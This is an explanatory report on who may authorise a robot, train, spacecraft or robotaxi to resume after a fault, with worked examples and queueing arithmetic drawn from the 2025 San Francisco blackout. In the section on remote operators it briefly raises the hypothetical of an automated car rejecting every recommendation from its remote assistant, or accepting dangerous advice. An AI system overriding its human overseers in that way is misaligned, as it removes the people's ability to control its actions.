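| Task | The task and the type of operation | Deliver 11 vials, as in the order the pharmacist has amended |
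| Settings | A hash of the exact settings | A hash of the speed, load and route |
| Approver | An identifier and a signature | The technician signs for the floor and route, the pharmacist for the vials and the order |
| Time | Issue and expiry times | Issued at 14:09:30; start by 14:11; cabinet closed by 14:15 |
| Fault | No separate field | This collision only |
| Place | No separate field | From this corridor to the ward cabinet, without detours |
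| Conditions | No separate field; the software checks calibration and interlocks itself | The technician walks ahead, the tray is level, and the scanner and radio link work |

The token also has a general field for its scope, which could hold the last three entries. These entries matter because a hash protects only the data it is computed from. If a visitor knocks the tray sideways at 14:10, the signature, settings and expiry time all remain valid, although the robot must not move. The robot therefore has to measure the conditions again just before it starts.

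LAP also has a gap at the most important point for resumption. When an interlock trips, the running task pauses, and Zhu and colleagues allow it to resume automatically without specifying a new token. That may be acceptable after somebody briefly opens an instrument's door, but on the tray robot it would bypass the whole exchange. A robot that works near people should treat resumption after contact as a new task that needs a new token. LAP already works this way after an emergency stop, which ends the task as failed.

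The protocol has no implementation yet, and Zhu and colleagues support it with arguments rather than tests. They acknowledge that it can't protect against an approver who signs without reading, or against instrument software that ignores the tokens. They recommend rate limits and a second approver for hazardous operations to address the first problem, and they rely on physical interlocks for the second.

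### When the permission expires

A permission should last no longer than the first of its supports to fail:

*expiry = the earliest of (latest start for the task, time at which any check goes out of date, end of supervision)*

For the tray robot, the task sets the limit, because the carry must start by 14:11. The technician is free until 14:30, and the checks hold as long as nobody touches the robot. The pharmacist and the technician finish signing at 14:09:30. If the robot sets off at 14:10, it has one minute to spare in case people in the corridor delay it.

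If the pharmacist's signature arrives at 14:11:20, the request is already void. The robot would finish 20 seconds late, which may well be harmless to the medicine, but neither the robot nor the technician has the authority to decide that. The pharmacist could set a new limit, which would change the task and require a new request. Otherwise the hospital has to discard the vials and send a new tray. The system's designer should decide this beforehand, because someone looking at a waiting robot and 11 apparently good vials will be tempted to extend the deadline.

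An expiry time also depends on the clocks agreeing. If the robot's clock is a minute slow, the robot will accept the permission until 14:12, a minute too late. It can avoid this by timing the permission itself, starting when it sends the request. A permission with three minutes left at 14:08 would then lapse after 180 seconds on the robot's timer, whatever the pharmacy's clock shows.

### What cancels it, and what happens when the link drops

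Several events should cancel a permission before it expires: a new fault, a failed condition, a change of software or tool, a cancelled order, an emergency stop, or any approver's decision to withdraw. If the robot is already moving, cancelling the permission should make it go to a safe place and stop there.

A cancellation has no effect until it reaches the robot. For access across laboratories, Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on short expiry times. For long-running permissions, the instrument's software can also check with the issuing laboratory that the permission is still valid. A robot with a three-minute permission could check once before it starts and otherwise rely on the expiry time.

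For longer jobs, LAP's *leases* are a useful model. An agent that has reserved an instrument must keep renewing the reservation, or it lapses and frees the instrument for others. A hospital could apply the same rule to the permission to move. The longest that a robot could then keep working after somebody cancels is

*time left on the lease + time to reach a safe stop*

With a ten-second lease and a speed of 1 metre per second, the tray robot could travel up to 10 metres before it began to stop. A two-second lease would cut this to 2 metres, but the robot would stop at every dead spot in the hospital's radio coverage. Since the floor scanner already protects people in the robot's path, ten seconds is probably the better choice.

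The link can also fail at other points in the exchange:

| When the link drops | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Before the answer arrives | Stay stopped, let the request expire and call somebody by another route |
| After the answer arrives, before the start | Start only if the conditions don't require a working link |
| While the robot is moving | Continue until the lease runs out, then go to a safe place |
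| After the start, before the approver receives confirmation | Ignore a second copy of the permission and report that it has already started |

The permission for the tray robot requires a working link, so it lapses if the radio fails at 14:10. The hospital may lose a tray of medicine as a result. A pharmacist who thinks this is too strict can drop the condition, since the technician is walking with the robot anyway.

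### Trains after an emergency brake

Railways have had to solve the same problem with much heavier vehicles. The European Train Control System (ETCS) monitors a train's speed and how far it may go. If the train passes the point where its authority ends, for instance, the on-board equipment applies the emergency brake. Railway staff call this a *trip*. The European Union Agency for Railways' *ERTMS Operational Principles and Rules* (2022), a consultation draft, sets out what follows:

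1. The driver assumes that the situation is dangerous and does whatever is necessary to reduce the danger.
2. The driver acknowledges the trip on the display and tells the signaller, who controls traffic on the line.
3. The signaller checks the conditions for the route, other restrictions and temporary speed limits.
4. The signaller issues a numbered instruction that gives permission to proceed and contains any restrictions.
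5. The driver selects "Start" and restarts the train.

The acknowledgement corresponds to a reset. It clears the state of the equipment, but only the signaller's instruction authorises the driver to continue. The decision involves both of them because the driver can see the track ahead and the signaller knows about the rest of the route.

By default, the permission requires the driver to run *on sight*, slowly enough to stop short of an obstacle, unless the signaller can establish that the track is free as far as the permission extends. On lines without trackside signals, the driver must also stop at the next marker board unless the signaller has given permission to pass it. A robot's permission could be limited in the same way, allowing it to continue only to the next corridor junction, where it must ask again.

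The rules also cover two exceptions that matter for robots. If a driver has to move the train backwards at once to escape danger, they can do so without waiting for the permission to proceed, then report to the signaller once the train has stopped. If the data link fails during the procedure, the driver still needs permission, so they inform the signaller, who makes the same checks and issues a different instruction.

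The draft shows how the agency wanted the procedure to work, but not how often staff follow it or how many accidents it prevents. The wording in force may differ, because the EU amended its rail operating rules in 2023. Railway companies had until 28 June 2024 to adapt, according to the European Union Agency for Railways. Deciding whether a train may proceed is also easier in one respect than deciding whether a robot may resume, because a signaller who knows that the track is free has answered most of the question. The tray robot needs a clear route too, but even with one, its vials may not be fit to use.

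### Spacecraft in safe mode

In its standard for operating uncrewed spacecraft, the European standards body ECSS (2008) defined two levels of autonomy after a failure. At level F1, the spacecraft identifies the anomaly, reports it to the ground, isolates the failed equipment and puts itself into a safe state. At level F2, it also returns to its normal configuration and resumes the mission. A spacecraft could therefore have the authority to put itself into a safe state but not to resume the mission.

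The revised edition (ECSS, 2025) replaced that text last October, and its clause on fault management no longer uses the two levels. It still separates the two kinds of authority, but now by how serious the failure is. The spacecraft must recover from many failures by itself, at the lowest level that can deal with them, and pass the rest upward until they reach the ground. It may enter safe mode only if a failure affects a critical function of the whole spacecraft. After that, "Recovery from safe mode shall be undertaken under ground control."

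This resembles a standing permission for minor faults combined with an individual decision for serious ones. Once ground controllers have isolated any failed or suspect unit and given the command, the spacecraft must complete the return to normal operation by itself.

ECSS also has a rule for spacecraft that carry a schedule of timed commands. If somebody switches the schedule off and on again, the spacecraft must not release the commands whose time passed while it was off. A robot needs the same rule after a stop. Otherwise, a command queued for 14:09 to open the cabinet might run as soon as the robot restarts, while a nurse has a hand in the door.

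Some of the spacecraft rules would not suit a hospital. Controllers can force a change of mode that the spacecraft normally forbids, for example at the end of its life, and ECSS notes that doing so voids the requirements on the equipment's safety. That is reasonable when the only likely loss is an old satellite, but nobody should have such an override for a robot with people in reach. Spacecraft can also wait far longer than the three minutes the vials have. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that safe mode last at least ten days beyond the longest period in which the Sun blocks communication. ECSS explains in the standard's scope that every mission adapts it, so a particular spacecraft may follow different rules.

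*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for robots in general. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into categories. A robot that enters safe mode after a failure is an example of safety and risk mitigation, while a human who authorises restarts after failures is an example of control and coordination. These examples don't show how many of the sources require a human to approve a restart.

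### After somebody is hurt

If the collision had injured a visitor, nobody should consider a request to resume the delivery. The task ends, the robot goes out of service, and its return becomes a separate decision that may take weeks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists the steps in order: make the situation safe and protect people, preserve the evidence, find the technical and organisational causes, correct them, and validate the correction before the robot returns.

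Recovery can destroy the evidence. Sweeping up the glass removes the traces of where the tray was, recalibrating the camera erases the error that may have caused the collision, and restarting the computer clears its memory. Many recording systems also overwrite their oldest data, so a robot that keeps 30 minutes of video and goes on recording while it waits 40 minutes for an engineer will lose its footage of the collision. The robot should copy the recording to protected storage as soon as it detects contact. Somebody should photograph the scene before clearing it, unless this would delay help for the injured person.

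The survey recommends that logs record the software and model versions, the hardware, the task, and what the robot observed, proposed and did. They should also include authorisation decisions, human interventions and the outcome, with synchronised times. The hospital should also keep refused and expired requests to resume. If the technician's first two requests that day mentioned the overhanging shelf and both were denied, the approval of the third needs an explanation. ECSS similarly requires a spacecraft's anomaly report to include the data that triggered the detection, so that engineers can check whether the detector was right.

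Other robots may have the same defect. If this robot's scanner could not detect an overhanging shelf, every robot with the same scanner at the same height will also miss it. The hospital then has to suspend all standing permissions in the fleet that depend on the scanner, or restrict the robots to corridors without trolleys, until it has a fix.

### Faults that come back

A recurring fault is evidence that earlier recoveries treated a symptom and not its cause. Suppose a robot's tray normally slips once in 200 deliveries. If the slips are independent, the chance of three or more in 20 deliveries is about 1 in 7,500. Three slips in that span almost certainly mean something has changed, such as a worn gripper or a new kind of tray.

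At that point, the software should withdraw the standing permission for slipped trays until someone inspects the gripper. The draft railway rules are similar for on-board equipment that fails its self-test. The driver may switch it off and on again once. If it fails again, the driver tries to find the problem and, if that doesn't work, informs the signaller and asks for a different locomotive.

A repair that switches to spare equipment has a related risk, which is that the robot may later return to the suspect part. ECSS forbids a spacecraft to switch repeatedly between a main unit and its spare, or to return on its own to a unit suspected of having failed, although a reboot of the whole spacecraft can bring such a unit back into use. On the tray robot, an ordinary restart could similarly return a camera to service after the software had marked it as unreliable. The list of unreliable parts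 therefore has to survive a restart, and only a person who has inspected a part should be able to remove it from the list.

### Which tests to repeat after a repair or update

A robot that comes back from repair may no longer be the robot that passed the original tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analysing the impact of every change that could affect safety. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, whereas changes to the robot's body, its core behaviour, its physical authority or the hazards people face may require a new evaluation of the whole system. On the tray robot, the division might be:

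| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The same type of camera on the same mount | Calibration, and a few grasps and placements |
| A new type of gripper | Grip strength, payload settings, slipping, every recovery skill that uses the gripper, and the force of contact with a person |
| A software fix for overhanging shelves | Detection of shelves at many heights, false alarms, stopping distance, and earlier cases that worked |
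| A newly trained task model | The complete delivery, with faults introduced on purpose, and the monitor's ability to detect this model's errors |
| Permission to work in a new ward | The route, the people and the emergency arrangements there |

Repeating the task that failed is weak evidence of a repair. If *n* independent deliveries produce no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as roughly

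*3 / n*

at 95% confidence. After 30 perfect deliveries, the robot could still be failing in one delivery out of ten. To show by deliveries alone that it fails less than once in a thousand, the hospital would need about 3,000 of them without a failure. Tests that aim at the cause are much more efficient. An engineer can put shelves of different heights in front of the robot a hundred times in a morning, whereas the robot might need months of ordinary work to meet as many.

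An update can improve a robot's average performance but make it worse in the case that matters. A new model might complete 98% of deliveries instead of 95% but hold the tray at an angle that the old monitor was never tested to recognise. The survey warns against deploying an update just because its average benchmark score has improved. The hospital should also keep the previous version to go back to if the new one fails, although the old version needs checking too if the hardware has changed since.

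### Who signs, and when to involve a regulator

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves open how manufacturers, operators, maintainers and other organisations should share responsibility for incidents and changes. Within the hospital, a workable arrangement is for each person to sign only for what they can judge:

- The technician signs that the repair is complete and lists every part and setting it changed.
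- A safety engineer who did not do the repair signs that the tests cover those changes and that the robot passed.
- The head of pharmacy signs that the remaining risk to the medicines is acceptable.
- The manager responsible for the robots signs the return to service and sets its limits.

In a small hospital, one person may hold several of these roles, but whoever did the repair should not be the only one to judge it. If the manufacturer supplied the fix, its engineers may know more about the change than anyone at the hospital. Their signature can support the safety engineer's decision but can't replace it, because they don't know the hospital's corridors. The permission could also set limits for the first few days back in service, such as a lower speed or a technician within call, and a date for somebody to decide whether to lift them.

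A robot's provider may have to inform a regulator of an incident before changing the robot. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. As adopted in 2024, it generally gives the provider at most 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to the national authority, or 10 days if somebody has died. Until the provider has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A manufacturer that sends out a software fix the next morning, before informing the authority, could therefore break the law.

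It is harder to tell whether these duties apply to a particular robot. That depends on how the law classifies the robot, and the July 2026 amendment to the Machinery Regulation may affect the answer. The manufacturer has to check in the consolidated text whether the article covers its robot and from what date.

Article 73 requires a report but does not require the authority's consent to a restart. Consent is needed when an authority has withdrawn or restricted the right to operate, as the California DMV did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the 2023 collision. The company can then sign off the robot as ready, but must keep it out of service until the authority agrees.

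## Automated vehicles: permission to leave a standstill, and what happens when requests pile up

A robotaxi that has stopped in a traffic lane needs permission within minutes to move again, whereas a robotaxi company with a suspended permit can wait months for a regulator's answer. When hundreds of cars need permission at once, the people who handle the requests may not keep up.

### How a car stops, and how long it can stay there

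Manufacturers design an automated driving system for a particular *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions in which it should work. If the car is about to leave this domain, or a part that it needs for driving fails, the system carries out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. It finds the least dangerous place the car can still reach and stops there, which puts the car in a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this condition as a stable, stopped one that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*).

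A minimal risk condition has the lowest risk among the remaining options, but that risk may still be high. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish it from a safe state. They also argue that a car that brakes without assessing its surroundings has not carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. This fallback was unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

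Standards classify a stop in a traffic lane differently. SAE J3016 gives it as an example of "failure mitigation", which it separates from reaching a minimal risk condition. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, has one category for stops in a lane and another for stops on the road shoulder. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, so that a bad enough stop would no longer qualify. He adds that if a system just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3 of the SAE scale, which relies on a human to take over, rather than level 4.

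Even a tolerable stop gets riskier the longer it lasts, because every minute gives somebody another chance to drive into the car. Suppose the risk of a crash is *l* per minute in the lane and *s* per minute on the shoulder, and that moving from one to the other carries a one-off risk *m*. Moving is then the better choice if help is further away than

*m / (l − s)*

With invented values of 1 in 10,000 for *l*, 1 in 100,000 for *s* and 1 in 2,000 for *m*, the limit is about five and a half minutes. If a recovery truck takes half an hour to arrive, the risk is about 1 in 330 for staying in the lane and about 1 in 1,250 for moving to the shoulder and waiting there. If damaged steering makes the move ten times as dangerous, the car should stay in the lane unless help is more than 55 minutes away.

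Waiting for permission adds to the same risk. With these numbers, a car that waits in the lane for 15 minutes has already run three times the risk of the move itself.

### What the rules require before a car moves off

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. Its rule on leaving a minimal risk condition is short, and Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, quote it in an August paper on this transition. They also summarise the German and Swiss rules and the ISO standard:

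| Rule | Who is involved | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| EU implementing regulation | The car's self-checks, an operator (on board or remote), or both | They confirm that the cause of the stop is gone |
| German rules | A remote person, called the "technical supervision" | This person checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes and accepts one, or suggests another if the car asks |
| Swiss rules | A remote operator, or a driver on site | The operator checks and accepts a proposed manoeuvre; if the car can't drive itself away, only a driver on site may move it |
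| ISO 23793-1:2024 | A human, always | Resuming operation requires human interaction with the system |

If a car has stopped because of heavy rain, the EU regulation lets it drive on once it has established for itself that the rain has eased. The ISO standard requires a person to be involved, although "interaction" could mean as little as pressing a button. A manufacturer can satisfy both by always having a person confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

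The EU rule lets the car's own system clear it to move again, but an approval authority must assess that system before the car goes on the road. The self-check can therefore serve as permission granted in advance. That permission is weak if the check relies on the same camera that gave wrong information about the road before the stop.

Checking that the cause of the stop is gone is also a narrower test than the continuation condition. While the car waits for the rain to ease, a passenger may open a door and step into the road, or a cyclist may stop beside the front wheel. Driving off would then be dangerous even if the rain had eased.

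In the German procedure, as in the railway one, neither side normally decides alone. Either the car proposes something and a person accepts it, or the person suggests something and the car accepts it. Smith raises the possibility that a car might reject everything the remote assistant recommends and stay where it is. A car could also accept advice that it should reject. All seven companies that answered a US Senate inquiry claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but according to Senator Markey's office, a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

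The newest international rules deal mainly with safety before and during the stop. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A July notice from the United Nations (2026) explains that one of them, UN Regulation No. 185, will apply in every participating country that has not given notice that it disagrees or does not intend to apply it. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* describe an approach that relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

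The new rules' performance requirements establish when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or what the end state is, according to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance describes the expected end state as a full stop with the parking brake on. In April, the standards body SAE pointed out in *ADS* (2026) that, as a result, a manufacturer must report a car that fails to reach the condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define. If this held in practice, a car that stopped on a level crossing might not appear in the reports on failed stops, and regulators would find it harder to learn which stops need a quick release.

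### Staying, rejoining traffic or limping

Kröger and Brettin's main finding is that the rules leave this transition largely unspecified. The EU requires confirmation that the cause is gone but leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. They found no instructions for removing a car from the road when its fault persists. The rules also don't cover partial failures, such as the loss of a backup power supply in a car that can still drive.

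They look at privately owned cars and list nearly 30 possible reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, in three groups. Some arise within the car's domain, including collisions, software errors, a lost radio link, flash ice and passengers who grab the controls. Others arise at the limits of the domain, for instance when the sensors no longer provide reliable information. The last group covers whatever the designers did not consider. The reason for the manoeuvre determines what the operator has to check. For example, a clear view may be enough after a fog bank but proves little after a software error.

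The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" to a better place with reduced abilities. Kröger and Brettin see a strong reason to get a car out of a motorway traffic lane, but they list three ways the attempt could make things worse. The connection could fail halfway, the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the movement could confuse drivers who expected the car to stay still. All three raise *m* in the formula above.

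The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop, but rejoining fast traffic from a standstill is dangerous. The operator may therefore leave the car there even if the rain has stopped and the car passes every self-check. Rejoining traffic is less dangerous on city streets, because the difference in speed is smaller and other drivers are used to stopped cars.

Sometimes the operator has no acceptable option, because both staying and moving exceed the risk that society accepts. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this by keeping the car off any stretch of road where the only available stop would be unacceptable, even if the car can drive that stretch well. Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to remote driving, which they would allow only where the car can still carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection fails. Both proposals could rule out many narrow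 roads and tunnels.

To examine the decisions in detail, Kröger and Brettin built *scenario trees* for five of the reasons. Each tree starts with one cause, such as a failure of the car's internal power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. They developed the trees in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants.

In most of the cases, the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. But in some, it would have broken traffic rules or exceeded its own design limits as it kept driving, which raises the question of whether somebody should monitor such cars continuously. In many branches, the car eventually returned to the road temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, and the operator was responsible.

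The trees are useful for finding situations that a rule should cover, but they can't show how common each situation is. The branches have no probabilities, the participants had to make many assumptions to keep the trees manageable, and about 22 of the listed reasons have no tree yet.

### Doubts about the remote operator

Kröger and Brettin call it paradoxical that engineers build automated cars to remove human error and then hand the hardest situations to a human. The operator may have had nothing to do for hours when a request arrives. They must then understand the situation inside the car, the traffic around it and the technical fault, possibly while responsible for other cars. Kröger and Brettin consider errors "rather likely", although they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

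A remote operator relies mainly on the stranded car for information. If a manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, EU rules require the car to provide views of its interior and surroundings, but a fault can also affect the cameras that supply these views.

Kröger and Brettin think a better driving system could do much of this work, including checking its own condition and planning how to leave the standstill. They consider this technically feasible but difficult and expensive, and they still think outside help is essential while automated cars are new. They did not test any operators, so their doubts rest on reasoning and on research into similar jobs.

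Field data could settle some of this, but companies publish little of it. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that none of the seven companies in the Senate inquiry disclosed how often their remote assistants intervene.

Kröger and Brettin also don't discuss fleets, except to note that a road shoulder may not have room for several stopped cars at once, a problem San Francisco had already had on a much larger scale.

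### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross. The car waits at the junction until the assistant answers.

In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that it detected signal failures from about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active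 fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first full account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the trouble to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports instead that the 5G network failed and the cars lost contact. Local gaps in coverage may have contributed, but Waymo's filing attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests.

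Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a stop that a car can't end without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark signals, since ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour also caused some, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it got.

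SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since 829 cars made 1,593 stops. According to the authority, Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

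These were requests for confirmation while driving, not for permission to resume after a fault. Nothing on the cars had broken, and nobody had to reset them. Their designers had foreseen the situation, and most of the cars could probably have crossed safely without confirmation. The blackout therefore provides no evidence on how well remote staff judge whether a damaged machine may continue.

The lesson about capacity also applies to robots because the arrangement is the same. A stopped machine sends a request to a limited group of people and must stay where it is, in the way, until one of them answers. A company can plan for a steady trickle of requests when they arise independently, but a blackout, flood, faulty update or network failure produces them all at once.

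Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Smith speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays much longer than the shortage of staff alone would. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering requests in order of arrival can waste effort, because the second car in a row can't use its permission until the first one has moved.

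### What changed afterwards

Waymo reports two changes aimed at the backlog. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so the company can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the company told city supervisors at a March hearing that it had also created a kind of triage for operational problems and given its emergency hotline staff more training. Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity.

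In February, Waymo (2026) said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Most cars need no help at any given moment, so the ratio is not alarming in itself, but it leaves little spare capacity if they all need it at once. Most of these assistants can only give advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

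On 28 April 2026, California approved new automated vehicle rules, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as a comprehensive update. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and officials can use electronic boundaries to restrict access to an area in an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

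The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the DMV may restrict a company's fleet size, operating locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it. A limit on fleet size could address the capacity problem if the DMV tied it to the number of requests a company can answer at once. The 30-second rule covers calls from emergency crews, so a company could comply with it while its cars wait much longer for answers to their own requests.

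### A queue, worked through

The following numbers are invented, since Waymo has not published how many requests arrived per minute that evening. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they clear 40 a minute. If 35 arrive each minute, cars rarely wait long. If 60 arrive, 20 more join the queue every minute:

*requests waiting = (arrivals per minute − 40) × minutes*

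*wait for a new request = requests waiting / 40*

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a request now will wait 15 minutes for a 30-second answer, even though the operators have worked without a break and done nothing wrong. If the surge ends and arrivals drop to 10 a minute, the operators will need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, which overstates the queue for a small fleet because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. Suppose there are 1,200 cars and each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. That also produces 60 requests a minute at first, but the rate falls as more cars stop and wait. About 310 are waiting after half an hour, and the queue levels off at 400, with a wait of ten minutes. A third of the fleet is then standing still, and in a city some of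 those cars will be in the way of ambulances.

The time per answer matters as much as the number of operators. Thirty seconds may be enough to confirm that a junction is clear. Two minutes would be quick for deciding whether a car may drive on after a collision, and at that rate 20 operators could answer only ten requests a minute.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect in the example with 60 requests a minute | Main weakness |
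|---|---|---|
| More staff | 30 operators keep up | Most have little to do on an ordinary day |
| Standing permission | No queue builds if the cars settle at least a third of the cases themselves | One bad rule affects every car |
| Group decisions | If five cars wait at each of 12 junctions, 12 decisions replace 60 | The cars' surroundings differ |
| Fewer requests | If the requests stop after ten minutes, 200 are waiting instead of 600 | The cars still have to get off the road |

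**More staff** help only if they are available when the surge begins. If ten extra operators arrive after half an hour, they stop the queue from growing, but 600 cars are still waiting. Clearing that queue within 20 minutes while requests keep coming would take 45 operators in total. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Sharing a reserve would be cheaper than each company keeping its own, but in a city-wide blackout all of them could need it at once.

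**Standing permission** lets cars proceed without asking each time. For example, a person could confirm once that the power is out in a region and mark it as blacked out, and each car could then cross more dark signals there without asking. This suits a fact that is the same for everybody, that somebody can check independently, and that the car's ordinary rules already cover. But if the rule were wrong at one dark junction in a thousand, 7,000 crossings would include about seven errors, possibly before anyone noticed the pattern. The permission should therefore lapse when the power returns, and it should exclude junctions where police are directing traffic.

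**Group decisions** keep a person involved but let one answer apply to several cars. Even if each decision takes a minute because the operator has to look at a whole junction, 12 operators could handle the 12 junctions in the example. The operator can decide only what the cars have in common, such as that the signal is dark and traffic is taking turns. Each car still has to check its own surroundings, for example whether a pedestrian is standing in front of it. One person looking at the whole junction can also release the cars in an order that clears the jam, which would address Smith's observation.

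Engineers can reduce the number of requests by removing confirmations that add little safety. Waymo introduced its confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and says it is now adapting them to its present scale. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, went further after the March hearing and argued, according to CBS News, that less human interference would make the cars safer. The blackout supports him on routine crossings, but it can't show how many confirmations prevented a mistake. Before removing a check, a company should find out how often the assistants answered "no".

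A company can also reduce requests by taking cars off the road early. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, and the new alert should shorten that delay. Requests don't fall immediately, since a car on its way to a parking place may have to cross more dark signals.

None of these remedies is enough when the cars really can't continue. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams in November because they couldn't navigate flooded streets in a storm. Even an operator who answers within a second can't help a car that can't drive through the water, so the company has to keep cars away from such streets or send people to fetch them.

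Whichever remedy a company chooses, it should answer urgent requests first rather than take them in order of arrival. With 20 operators, one finishes a request every second and a half on average, so a car blocking a fire engine could get an answer within seconds if its request went to the front. This would hardly delay the other 600 cars.

Some requests expire, such as the tray robot's request to resume, which was valid for three minutes. In a queue that grows as in the first example, the wait reaches three minutes after six minutes of overload, and every such request that arrives later expires before anybody reads it. If expired requests stay in the queue, operators waste time on permissions that nobody can use, and if the robots automatically resend them, the queue grows even faster. The software should delete a request when it expires, and call somebody nearby as soon as the expected wait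 is longer than the time left.
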